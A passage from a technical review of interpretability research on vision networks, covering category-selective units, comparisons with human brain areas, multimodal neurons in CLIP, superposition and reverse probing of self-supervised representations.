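Prince and colleagues then tested whether the network relies on the selective units to recognise things. They froze the network and trained a linear layer on top to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A penalty on large weights pushed most weights towards zero, so that each class relied on relatively few units. The penalty raised the share of weights smaller than 0.001 from 5.4 to 85.4 per cent, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On average, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 61.5 per cent of images.

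They set the face-selective units in all seven layers to zero and measured the change in accuracy for each class, without retraining the model. They did the same for the units selective for scenes, bodies and words. Each of these "lesions" gives a profile of 1,000 drops in accuracy, one per class. On average, the profiles for different domains were almost uncorrelated (0.02), and those for faces and scenes had a slightly negative correlation (−0.21).

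Removing the face units lowered top-five accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points on the ten classes it affected most. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on those same classes by 2.4 points. To avoid picking out classes that had done badly by chance, Prince and colleagues identified the ten using half of the test images and measured the loss on the other half. Removing equal numbers of random units from each layer caused losses that hardly varied between classes.

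Removing a group of units also tended to reduce accuracy more for classes that had activated the group more strongly in the intact network, with an average correlation of −0.57. For faces, removing only the most selective 1 per cent of units in each layer gave a similar correlation of −0.54. This is better evidence than a difference in averages, because it shows that later processing relies on these units for some images and not for others.

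However, the lesions removed groups of units, so the effect of removing a single unit remains unknown. It is also unclear whether the damage depends on removing units in particular. Removing the direction in a layer along which faces differ most from other pictures might do similar damage, even if that direction doesn't line up with any unit. The control lesions removed only random units, so they didn't test this possibility.

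The classes most affected also show the limits of the labels "face-selective" and "word-selective". ImageNet has no class for faces. Removing the face units most impaired recognition of several dog breeds and of objects that people often appear with, such as "seat belt" and "cradle". Removing the word units impaired recognition of insects, padlocks, wallets and dust jackets. Prince and colleagues suggest that the word units' link with insects may come from the scarcity of lettering in ImageNet, or from the thin lines that insects and letters share. The localizer set has no dogs or insects, so a unit that responds to dogs' heads as well as human faces, or to thin dark lines of any kind, can pass as selective for faces or words.

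### Eight more networks and the human brain

Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, extended the test to eight self-supervised ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet. SimCLR, PIRL and three versions of MoCo are contrastive, Barlow Twins and VICReg reduce redundancy between coordinates, and the eighth network is SwAV. The result therefore doesn't depend on one loss or on the old AlexNet design.

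Janini and Cichy selected candidate units using 150 images each of faces, scenes and objects. A unit qualified if it responded significantly more to its preferred category than to each of the other two. They then tested the candidates on two further image sets, including the colour images from Prince and colleagues. In the last stage of the networks, the candidates showed the same preferences on these sets. On average, 3.6 per cent of the units in that stage were face-selective and 3.2 per cent were scene-selective. These shares can't be compared with the 35.7 per cent in fc6, because that figure covers four domains, comes from a different kind of layer and is based on a laxer significance threshold.

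In earlier layers, units that had passed the selection test did not keep their preferences on the new images. This qualifies the finding of selective units at every depth in AlexNet, since some of the early ones may be selective only for the pictures used to find them. Even for the last stage, the check is less strict than the percentages suggest, because Janini and Cichy averaged the responses of all the face candidates, and separately those of all the scene candidates, before testing them on the new images. Some individual candidates could have failed without changing the result.

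They also compared these units with activity in the face and place areas of the brain, recorded by a scanner while 32 people viewed 5,152 images in 40 conditions, including animals, round and angular objects, and empty rooms. Across the 40 conditions, the average response of the networks' face units correlated with that of the face area at 0.73, and the average response of the scene units correlated with that of the place area at 0.93. Without the images of the preferred category, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.83, so a simple preference for faces or scenes doesn't fully explain the match. Like the face area, the face units responded more to round objects than to angular ones, and more to animals than to other objects. They also responded more to objects that happen to look like faces than to similar objects that don't.

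Several effects found in the brain did not appear consistently in the networks:

| Effect in the human brain area | Networks with the same effect | Networks with the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|
| Face area: more response to cartoon faces than to objects | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Face area: more response to eyes alone than to objects | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Face area: category matters more than the size of the image | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
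| Place area: more response to an empty room than to several pieces of furniture | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Place area: category matters more than the size of the image | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The result for cartoon faces is probably the most damaging to the claim that these units match human concepts. People call a line drawing of a face a face, but in half of the networks the "face" units responded more to ordinary objects than to cartoon faces. They seem to track the look of a photographed face more than the concept. The furniture result may reflect the training images. In a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Janini and Cichy found that about a third showed a scene a person could walk through, but only 0.2 per cent showed an empty room.

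Janini and Cichy tested an untrained ResNet-50 but no supervised one. Their study therefore can't show whether training with labels would add selective units, or whether a classifier's face units would respond to cartoons.

Prince and colleagues had made a similar comparison with the brain, using 515 everyday photographs. They predicted activity in each brain area from the network units with the matching preference, allowing only a few weights, all positive. The correlations for the main areas were 0.58 for faces, 0.69 for scenes, 0.48 for bodies and 0.28 for words. A supervised AlexNet gave similar results, which again suggests that labels make little difference to these four domains. The restriction on the weights was essential, because with ordinary regression face units could also predict the place area fairly well, and scene units could predict the face area.

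Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, tested 35 networks with a human localizer. Every pretrained network had robust selective units, but across the same 515 photographs, their responses correlated less with the brain's (a median of 0.56) than one person's brain responses did with another's (0.71). Unlike the human place area, for example, the networks' place units did not respond less to scenes with people in them. Janini and Cichy found a higher figure, 0.93, partly because they averaged over many images in each condition, which hides differences between individual photographs. Dipani and Ratan Murty's work is a conference abstract and doesn't separate supervised from self-supervised networks.

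### Selectivity in untrained networks

Untrained networks are a necessary check because a network's design and the test pictures might be enough to produce selective units. Each unit in an untrained network computes a random mixture of image properties. The localizer categories differ in these properties, since words consist of thin strokes and faces are smooth ovals. A unit will therefore often have a slightly higher average response to one category, and with 288 images per category, a slight difference is enough to pass the selectivity test. This probably explains why 14.6 per cent of the untrained fc6 units passed, and why their preferences disappeared with new pictures. Janini and Cichy found the same failure in their untrained ResNet-50, and Dipani and Ratan Murty found no robust selective units in any untrained network.

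The main opposing evidence comes from *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021). They gave AlexNet random weights 100 times and found an average of 250 face-selective units among the 43,264 in conv5, or about 0.58 per cent. Chance would produce about 22 at their significance threshold. The units responded more to whole faces than to scrambled ones, and still preferred faces across four new sets of face images. Baek and colleagues also found units selective for other objects, and concluded that some selectivity can arise before any learning.

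A difference between the tests may explain the conflict. The new sets that Baek and colleagues describe contain only faces, whereas Prince and colleagues, and Janini and Cichy, also used new pictures of the other categories. A unit that happens to respond weakly to the original non-face pictures would pass a test with only new faces but could fail one that also used new non-face pictures.

Baek and colleagues also treated each position in a channel's map as a separate unit. They found that selectivity differed between positions in the same channel, even though all positions share one filter. No filter produced a disproportionate number of face units. A channel that detected faces would respond to them wherever they appeared, so if a unit is a whole channel, these results are weak evidence that untrained networks have face units.

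The untrained controls make it unlikely that the network design and the test pictures alone account for the selective units in trained networks, but they don't show which part of training is responsible. Neither Prince and colleagues nor Janini and Cichy tested a colouring network or a masked autoencoder, so their results can't separate the effect of a contrastive loss from that of learning anything useful about photographs. The role of the photographs is also uncertain. Prince and colleagues suspect that there are few body units because ImageNet lacks varied poses and social scenes. They propose changing the training images while keeping the design and the loss the same. Konkle and Alvarez had done this with IPCL, but they measured only how well it matched the brain, not how selective its units were.

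### From four domains to finer concepts

Faces, bodies, scenes and words are easy cases because they look very different from one another. Prince and colleagues conclude that these categories have especially distinctive image statistics. Supervised classifiers also have units for narrower things, such as lamps and dogs' heads. A unit tuned to smooth ovals with dark spots could respond more to faces than to scenes, words, cars and guitars in a localizer and still not distinguish a human face from a dog's. In a test with hundreds of categories, the unit would also have to respond more to faces than to the categories most similar to them.

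In *Comparing Object Selectivity in Visual Cortex and Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Cortinovis, Hebart and Bracci (2025) looked for units selective for finer categories, namely bodies, hands and tools. They used a self-supervised ResNet-18 with an additional loss that makes neighbouring units respond alike, so that selective units form clusters as they do in the brain. They took the 25 most selective units from each category's clusters and tested them on 200 pictures of bodies, hands, tools and other objects. Of the 25 pictures that most activated the body units, 17 showed bodies. The top 25 pictures for the hand units included 13 of hands, and the top 25 for the tool units included 12 of tools. The counts for the corresponding human brain areas were higher, at 21 for bodies, 19 for hands and 18 for tools.

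On average, the tool units responded about 1.7 times as strongly to tools as to everything else, but their preference for tools was not significantly stronger than for other inanimate objects. When Cortinovis and colleagues replaced the pictures with unrecognisable versions that kept only local texture, the preference for tools nearly vanished, while the body units still favoured bodies. A hammer looks much like other small objects, and people group it with pliers mainly because of what both are used for. A loss that only compares images does little to produce that grouping. But these were the most selective units in one unusual type of network, and without a supervised version for comparison, we can't tell whether labels would have produced better tool units.

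van Dyck and Dobs (2026), in *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, covered a much wider range, with hundreds of object categories. They ranked the categories by how strongly each engaged selective features, in the human visual cortex and in deep networks, and found only moderate agreement between the rankings. A few mostly semantic properties explained the brain's ranking, whereas the networks' ranking depended on a larger number of mostly visual ones. Their conference abstract concerns deep networks in general, so it doesn't show that a lack of labels causes the difference. It does fit the idea that a category gets selective units in a network to the extent that it looks distinctive.

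If that idea is right, success with four visually distinctive domains is little evidence of success with concepts that people define by use or by fine differences in appearance. Labels might matter more for those concepts. An ImageNet classifier has to separate screwdrivers from hammers and one breed of terrier from another, and give the same answer for screwdrivers that look different, whereas a contrastive network only has to distinguish one photograph from another. None of these studies compared individual units in a classifier and a contrastive network of the same design across hundreds of such categories.

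## What units respond to in CLIP, which learns from captions

Training on captions makes CLIP more likely to group a hammer with a pair of pliers, because people write "tools" under pictures of both. We can therefore use CLIP to study what units respond to when the training signal is human language instead of a fixed list of classes, but not to test whether concepts appear in single units without any labels.

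### Whether captions count as supervision

Radford and colleagues describe CLIP as learning from "supervision contained in natural language". They contrast this with most unsupervised and self-supervised methods, which learn a representation without connecting it to words. They see the difference between captions and class labels as mainly practical. Annotators usually produce class labels by sorting pictures into a fixed set of classes, whereas the web already holds a vast number of captions.

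CLIP needs very little paid annotation, but its captions name human concepts. They therefore count as supervision when the question is whether a network can arrive at those concepts without being given them. Captions are a looser signal than class labels, since a photograph of a dog may have the caption "Sunday at the beach", and CLIP has no output reserved for dogs. They also cover much that ImageNet's classes leave out, such as celebrities, cities, moods and styles of drawing.

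The captions may matter more than the contrastive loss. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) also looked at an early version of CLIP that learned to generate captions word by word, with no contrastive loss. They thought its features were "pretty similar" to the contrastive model's, but give no figures. This fits with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a ResNet-18 trained to help write captions also developed many object detectors.

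### How Goh and colleagues examined the units

Goh and colleagues studied the image encoders of four CLIP models, mainly RN50-x4, a scaled-up ResNet-50. They treated each channel of the last convolutional layer as a unit, and RN50-x4 has about 2,560 such channels. The only layer after it is an attention-pooling layer, which combines all positions in the image into one vector and projects that vector into the space shared by images and captions.

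They started with the dataset images that most activated each unit. They also turned English words into pictures of text and noted which words activated the unit most. A third method, feature visualisation, adjusts the pixels of an image step by step until the unit's activation is as high as possible. This works badly for a unit that responds to several kinds of picture, because the result shows only one of them or an unreadable mixture. They therefore steered the process towards a chosen theme, such as faces, text or logos, by maximising

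$$f(g(x)) + w^\top \big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the activity of an earlier layer for the image $x$, and $f$ computes the unit's activation from that activity. The weights $w$ come from a linear probe trained to tell pictures of the theme from ordinary ones. Multiplying by the gradient $\nabla f$ gives most weight to the parts of the theme that affect the unit. When the theme is "face", the objective itself favours faces, so a face in the resulting picture is only a hint that the unit responds to faces, which has to be checked with real images.

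All of these methods concentrate on the strongest responses. To include weaker ones, Goh and colleagues divided the full range of a unit's activations into equal steps and drew the same number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the unit. They labelled more than 1,500 images and could estimate how likely an image is to belong to a category given the unit's response. These estimates don't show how many images of the category fail to activate the unit. Most images produce a response near zero, so many images from a rare category could be among them without being noticed.

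To estimate how many units were interpretable overall, the researchers examined a sample of 50 and made the judgements themselves, without a threshold like the one in Network Dissection. They judged 76 per cent to be interpretable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 64 to 88. Another 18 per cent were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things, and 6 per cent made no sense to the researchers.

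### People, places and emotions

Goh and colleagues sorted the units they could interpret into families. Some families, such as units for ordinary objects, would be familiar from a classifier. Others respond to particular people, fictional universes, brands, religions, holidays, art styles, emotions, or regions of the world. Some units respond to how many copies of a thing are in the picture, and a few respond to letter patterns such as "-ing".

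"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" estimates that about 4 per cent of the units are regional, meaning that they respond to a particular part of the world. In RN50-x4, 64 units (2.5 per cent) had geographic names for all five of their most activating words. This count leaves out units whose top words are only indirectly geographic, such as "hockey" for Canada, and a looser definition could raise the share to 8 per cent. Many regional units also respond to the corresponding part of an unlabelled world map.

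Three units received the detailed labelling. The responses below zero in the table are values from before the nonlinearity.

| Name given to the unit | Strongest responses | Weaker responses | Responses below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Trump himself, including caricatures and effigies | Mike Pence, Steve Bannon | Eminem, Martin Luther King, rainbow flags |
| Mental illness | Words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "therapy" | Drugs, sad or stressed faces | Sport, exercise, music events |
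| East Africa | Flags, country names | People of African descent | Weapons, symbols of other countries |

The evidence is strongest for the Trump unit. Roughly 650 images were labelled for it, and more than 90 per cent of those with an activation above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports that he is also the only person for whom a unit was found in every CLIP model. According to the paper, most people CLIP can recognise have no unit of their own and are represented by a combination of units.

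The East Africa unit's name depends on its strongest responses. At medium strength, which is much more common, the unit mostly responds to ethnicity, so the name fits only a small minority of the pictures that activate it. The name is imprecise even for the strongest responses, because the country name that activates the unit most is "Ghana", which is in West Africa.

CLIP can recognize a concept without having a single unit for it. OpenAI reports in its announcement of the work that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. The researchers looked for a San Francisco unit but didn't find one, and CLIP's representation of the city didn't break down neatly into units such as "California" and "city" either.

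### Photographs, drawings and written words

Goh and colleagues call many of these units multimodal because they respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. Unit 244 of RN50-x4 responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, and a picture of the word "spider". A unit for yellow responds to the colour and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". These units are all in the image encoder, which receives the words as pixels.

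Text in a picture can change what CLIP recognises. Goh and colleagues pasted words onto 1,000 ImageNet photographs, covering 7 to 8.5 per cent of the pixels, and classified the results with linear probes. With the word "trash" added, the probes classified 95.4 per cent of the pictures as waste containers, and with "$$$" they classified 36.4 per cent as piggy banks. The researchers had found both strings by looking for units that respond to particular text. But they changed the pictures rather than the units, so the experiment can't show that any one unit is responsible. For some emotions, they also directly raised a unit's activation in the last layer while the network processed a blank image, and this increased the match with the corresponding emotion word.

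Responding to many forms of a subject makes a unit more abstract, but doesn't necessarily align it better with a human concept. Network Dissection would count a response to the written word "dog" as an error, because there is no dog to outline. That seems too strict, since a reader would agree that the word is about dogs. The Trump unit's response to Mike Pence is a clearer mismatch, because a picture of Pence isn't a picture of Trump. Goh and colleagues compare their units to topics, which group things that tend to come up together.

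Some polysemantic units respond to things whose names have similar spellings. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues call such units "conjoined" and say the links may be coincidences. If the links are real, CLIP's ability to read text has given it a new way to mix unrelated concepts.

### What a unit contributes to the output

The pictures that activate a unit don't show how the unit affects CLIP's output. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied this effect for the hidden units of the MLP in ViT-B/32, a transformer version of CLIP. A unit adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the running sum of each token, but very little of this reaches the output directly. The indirect effect, which is the total change in the output when a unit's activation is held at its average,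 also reveals little, because many units carry the same information and later layers compensate.

Gandelsman and colleagues therefore isolated the second-order effect, the part of a unit's contribution that passes through one later attention head and then goes straight to the output. For unit $n$ in layer $l$ and image $I$,

$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l' > l}\ \sum_{h}\ \sum_{i} \big(p_i(I)\, a_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\, \big(P\, W^{l',h} w_n\big)$$

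The first bracket depends on the image. In it, $p_i$ is the unit's activation at token $i$, and $a_i^{l',h}$ is the attention weight from the class token to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l'$. The second bracket is a fixed vector in the image-text space, computed from the vector $w_n$ that the unit adds, the head's matrix $W^{l',h}$ and the final projection $P$.

Replacing all the second-order effects of layer 9 with their averages reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 29.6 per cent, while doing the same with the indirect effects left it at 52.3 per cent. Each unit's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2 per cent of images. It also lay close to a single direction, which explained 48.2 per cent of the variance. Keeping only that direction for every unit in a layer hardly changed accuracy.

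The directions in which units push CLIP's output turned out to be mixtures, so a unit isn't necessarily a detector for one concept, even if it matters for few images and always pushes the same way. Gandelsman and colleagues approximated each direction as a weighted sum of text embeddings, chosen from the 30,000 most common English words or from about 28,000 image descriptions. Unit 2914 pushes towards "yacht", "cabriolet", "motorhome" and a suit with pinstripes, and its strongest images include both cars and boats. Other units look more coherent, such as one whose leading words are "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". The researchers needed as many as 128 texts per unit to come close to the original accuracy, but many of the texts overlap in meaning, so they don't represent 128 separate concepts.

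They then used the mixtures to fool CLIP. To get dogs classified as deer, they found the units that push CLIP most strongly towards "deer", collected the other words those units push towards, and had an image generator draw dogs together with those things. CLIP classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 such pictures as deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random units. Success rates for the other four pairs of classes were between 5 and 8 per cent. So at least some of the unrelated meanings affect what CLIP recognises.

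Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, returned to the convolutional models and the layer that Goh and colleagues had studied. They used a larger model, RN50x16, whose attention-pooling layer has 48 heads. Each head weights the positions of the image in its own way and has its own matrix for turning channels into the image-text space. CLIP's output is therefore a sum of contributions from every pairing of a unit with a head:

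$$r^{n,h}(I) = \Big(\sum_i a_i^h(I)\, z_{i,n}(I)\Big)\, W_n^h$$

where $z_{i,n}$ is the activation of unit $n$ at position $i$, $a_i^h$ is the attention weight of head $h$, and $W_n^h$ is the row of the head's matrix that belongs to the unit.

Bu and Gandelsman estimated the main direction of each pair's contribution from a sample of images, then rebuilt CLIP's output using only that direction. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7 per cent. With one direction for each whole unit it dropped to 66.9 per cent, and with four it recovered to 70.0. The result for pairs follows from the formula, although the paper presents it as a finding. The sum in brackets is a single number and $W_n^h$ never changes, so a pair's contribution always lies along one line. The result for whole units is more informative, because a unit has 48 such lines, one for each head, yet using a single direction per unit lowers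 accuracy by less than four percentage points.

For the ablation, they ranked the pairs by the size of their largest contributions across 1,000 images. They kept the top 20 per cent and replaced the rest with their average contributions, which reduced accuracy by only about 5 per cent. Keeping the top 10 per cent of pairs gave an accuracy almost 38 per cent higher than keeping the top 10 per cent of whole units. The output depends on a minority of pairs, but not necessarily on a minority of units, because 20 per cent of the pairs is almost ten per unit on average.

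Some unit-head pairs have a narrower meaning than the unit alone. For example, unit 624 responds to butterflies, and its pairing with head 21 contributes most for butterfly patterns on clothing. But the pairs are still polysemantic. Bu and Gandelsman report that far more pairs than units have tightly clustered top images, but this raw count is weak evidence because there are 48 times as many pairs as units. Neither study included a classifier, and a classifier's output has no text space in which to interpret the directions.

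### CLIP compared with classifiers

Goh and colleagues call CLIP's units "qualitatively different from neurons previously studied in vision models", but add that similar units may exist undiscovered in those models. Their only example from those models is unit 483 of Inception v1, an ImageNet classifier, which responds to people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. They didn't search for or count multimodal units in a classifier. OpenAI calls the difference "a matter of degree" in its announcement.

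In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) used feature visualisation to compare hidden units in CLIP's transformers with those in transformer classifiers. One CLIP unit responds to images related to death, such as skeletons, zombies and bloody weapons, and another to images related to music, such as disco balls, loudspeakers and record players. Both of these units are in the tenth of twelve blocks, which fits the shift from colours to objects that *From Colors to Classes* (2025) found across the layers of vision transformers. Other CLIP units seem to respond to views from above or to many copies of one object. Ghiasi and colleagues report seeing no such units in the classifiers, where units responded to single objects or common backgrounds. But they show selected examples and don't count how many units of each kind they found. CLIP was also trained on far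 more varied pictures, so its captions may not fully explain the difference.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a feature in CLIP that responds to accidents in both news photographs and stylised drawings. In DINOv2, which is trained on images alone, the closest features respond to details such as crumpled metal. The paper's hypothesis is that language explains the difference. The features in both models come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity using a few features from a large learned set, so they aren't units of either model.

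The best evidence that the captions matter comes from *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), in which Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues used the concepts in Broden. They too tested directions instead of units, choosing the ones most important to an ImageNet classifier built on the encoder's output. They counted a direction as encoding a concept if it ranked pictures with the concept above pictures without it, with an average precision of at least 0.9. CLIP's ResNet-50 encoded 105 concepts that neither a supervised nor a fine-tuned version did, and its ViT-B/16 encoded 77 such concepts.

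They also tested ResNet-50 models trained by CLIP's method on ImageNet photographs with their original web text. Models trained with titles, or with titles and descriptions, encoded a fairly high number of concepts. When the text also included tags, the number was barely higher than for the supervised network. The models trained by CLIP's method all used the same kind of photographs and loss, so the type of text seems to explain the difference between them.

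Although the layer encoded more concepts, each direction in CLIP still encoded between 3 and 16 on average, depending on the model, and Crabbé and colleagues conclude that CLIP is highly polysemantic. The count probably overstates how mixed the directions are, because a direction that tracks kitchens would also separate pictures with ovens from pictures without them. It also covers only CLIP models, so it can't show that classifiers are any less mixed.

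*CoE* (2025) finds that CLIP's ResNet-50 is more polysemantic than one trained on ImageNet labels, but suggests that the test images may explain the difference. They came from ImageNet, which the classifier was trained on and CLIP was not, and 15 image patches may be too few to capture what a CLIP unit responds to.

There is therefore much better evidence that captions produce more abstract units than that they produce a larger share of units aligned with human concepts. Goh and colleagues could interpret 76 per cent of units in CLIP, and human raters had been able to describe a meaning for the same share in Bau and colleagues' scene classifier. The judges and standards differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives no reason to think that CLIP has a larger share of interpretable units.

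## The view that the single unit is the wrong place to look

CLIP can often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, yet Goh and colleagues found no unit for the city. Counting detectors would therefore suggest that CLIP lacks the concept. For this reason, some researchers think that examining single units is a poor way to find out what a network represents. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) summarise the case in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, noting that several units can carry the same information and one unit can respond to several concepts. Both problems may be less severe for directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's units.

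If that is right, counting aligned units understates what any network represents. It also biases the comparison between training methods if networks trained without labels spread their concepts over more units than classifiers do.

### How two units can represent three concepts

A layer has a few hundred or a few thousand units, and people have names for many more things than that. A layer can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across the units, which researchers call superposition. The table shows an invented layer with two units and three concepts. A later layer computes the three read-outs, and a positive read-out means its concept is present.

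| The picture shows | Unit 1 ($u_1$) | Unit 2 ($u_2$) | Dog read-out ($u_1 - u_2$) | Beach read-out ($u_2 - u_1$) | Lamp read-out ($u_1 + u_2 - 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A beach | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| A lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A dog on a beach | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds equally to dogs and lamps, and unit 2 to beaches and lamps. A later layer can still distinguish dogs, beaches and lamps. Network Dissection could find at most two of the three concepts, because it assigns each unit only its best-matching concept.

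Responding to several concepts also lowers a unit's score. Suppose again that dogs cover 5 per cent of the image area and a unit's mask covers 0.5 per cent. If half of the mask falls on dogs and half on lamps, the IoU for dogs is 0.048, and the unit still passes the 0.04 threshold. If the mask is divided equally among three such concepts, the IoU for each drops to 0.031, and the unit doesn't count as a detector for any of them. A layer of such units could have no detectors and still represent every concept in a form that later layers can use.

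In the last row of the table, a dog on a beach produces the same activity as a lamp, so the later layer can't distinguish them. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely appear together.

There are three concepts here and only two units, so rotating the layer's coordinates can't separate the concepts, although it could separate "dog" from background brightness in the two units that mixed them.

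A group of units can also match a concept more closely than any of its members does. Suppose 5 per cent of pictures contain a dog, and each of three units fires for 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 10 per cent of the others. Only 30 per cent of the pictures that activate one unit show a dog. If the units make their mistakes independently, the figure rises to 77 per cent for pictures that activate two particular units and 96 per cent for those that activate all three. However, all three fire together for only about half of the dog pictures, and combining units doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes.

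All of this shows only that a layer can represent concepts that its individual units don't match. Researchers have to measure whole layers to find out whether this happens in self-supervised models.

### Predicting clusters from concepts

A linear probe predicts a concept from a layer's activity. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) did the reverse in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*. They sorted a network's representations of ImageNet photographs into 1,000 clusters with K-means, a method for grouping nearby vectors. Then they trained a linear model to predict each photograph's cluster from a list of the concepts in it. If the list predicts the cluster well, the network groups photographs in a way that people can describe.

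The concepts included ImageNet's 1,000 classes, other objects, types of scene, materials, textures, colours and photographic styles. ImageNet has human labels only for its own classes, so existing networks trained on other labelled datasets supplied the other labels.

The score is the mutual information between clusters and concepts, which is the amount by which knowing the concepts reduces uncertainty about the cluster:

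$$I(f_K, y) = H(f_K) - H(f_K \mid y)$$

Here $f_K$ is the photograph's cluster and $y$ is its list of concepts. The entropy $H(f_K)$ is the uncertainty about the cluster before seeing the list, and $H(f_K \mid y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The linear model's cross-entropy loss on held-out photographs estimates the remaining uncertainty. A better model could only lower that loss, so the score is conservative.

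For example, suppose a network sorts pictures into four equal clusters: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. The entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If the labels give both colour and shape, no uncertainty remains, so the score is 1.39. If they give only shape, two clusters are still possible, so the remaining uncertainty is $\ln 2$ and the score is 0.69.

Reverse probing can also detect combinations of concepts that a linear probe would miss. Suppose the red squares lie at the top left of the embedding space, the blue squares at the bottom left, the blue circles at the top right and the red circles at the bottom right. No straight line separates red from blue, so a linear probe for colour does no better than guessing. But each cluster has a simple description, such as "red squares", so the reverse probe scores perfectly. Laina and colleagues found a comparable case in MoCo v2,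 where two clusters of photographs both matched ImageNet's class "French horn". The class label couldn't distinguish them, but the linear model could once the list of concepts included "person" and related labels.

They scored a wide range of networks, normalising the mutual information so that higher scores mean a closer match between clusters and concepts. The table gives scores for the longest-trained version of several of these networks.

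| Network | Training | Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Reverse-probing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 69.7 | 65.6 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 75.3 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | 71.1 | 69.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Barlow Twins | 73.5 | 69.4 |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 74.4 | 70.5 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50 | OBoW | 73.8 | 71.5 |
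| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | – | 83.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | DINO | 78.2 | 81.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | – | 94.4 |

The score broadly follows linear-probe accuracy, but methods that group images into clusters during training tend to do better than other methods with similar accuracy. PCL v2, a contrastive method that uses clusters, scored 68.9, while MoCo v2 scored 64.8 after a similarly short training run. Their linear-probe accuracies were almost the same, at 67.6 and 67.7 per cent. OBoW, SeLa and DeepCluster v2 also use clustering and do well, though SwAV, another clustering method, doesn't share the advantage. The measure probably favours clustering methods somewhat, because it begins by sorting the network's representations into clusters.

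The classifiers score higher than the self-supervised networks of the same design, by about 12 points for ResNet-50 and 13 for the transformer. This lead exaggerates the effect of labels on concepts in general, because the list of concepts included the 1,000 classes that the classifiers had learned to predict, and the clusters came from ImageNet's training photographs, which the classifiers had already learned to sort into those classes. The design of the network matters about as much as the labels do. DINO's score rises by almost 13 points when a transformer replaces the ResNet-50, which brings it close to the ResNet-50 classifier's.

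When Laina and colleagues used only ImageNet's own classes to explain the clusters, the first version of MoCo scored 47.7 and MoCo v3 scored 67.7. Adding scene types raised the first version's score by 2.9 points and MoCo v3's by only 0.3. So the better a self-supervised network is, the more closely its clusters match categories that it never received as labels. The match may depend partly on ImageNet's object-centred photographs. On scene photographs from Places365, four self-supervised networks scored between 54.8 and 58.3, but that test did not include a classifier.

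These results support the claim that self-supervised networks represent human concepts in the arrangement of whole vectors, but they don't show that individual units fail to match those concepts. K-means uses the distances between vectors, which stay the same when the coordinates rotate, so the score would be the same whether each concept had its own unit or none did.

### Concept clusters in four transformers

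A cluster that matches "terrier" shows that a network groups terriers together, but not whether it places them near other dogs. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) examined how such groups are arranged in four transformers of the same size: an ImageNet classifier, CLIP, DINO and MAE. All but CLIP were trained on the same photographs.

They treated a concept as a cluster of any shape, because they didn't want to assume that concepts form directions or round clouds. They took one small block of neighbouring tokens from each of about 320,000 ImageNet photographs and averaged it into a single vector. Then they compressed the vectors to fewer dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring vectors together, and looked for dense regions separated by sparse ones. They scored each vector's closeness to every cluster and used the scores to draw a map of the clusters for each layer,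 with similar clusters close together. They coloured each cluster by the general category of the photographs it came from.

In the sixth of the twelve blocks, the four models' maps looked about equally well organised, with clusters that mostly reflected shapes, textures and parts of objects. In the eleventh block, the classifier's map was visibly less organised by meaning than those of CLIP, DINO and MAE, which kept clusters of dogs and related animals well separated from the rest. The DINO and MAE maps also placed clusters for people's necks, shoulders and legs near one another. MAE's map is the most surprising, because reconstructing pixels does not directly require a model to group related objects.

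Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that training with labels leads a classifier to separate similar classes so that it doesn't confuse them. The classifier could then match ImageNet's classes very closely while losing the relations between them. Their figures fit this account, since the classifier's clusters suddenly moved much closer to ImageNet's classes near the end of the network. The account would also explain why the classifier does so well in reverse probing, which measures how well clusters match the classes but not how the clusters relate to one another.

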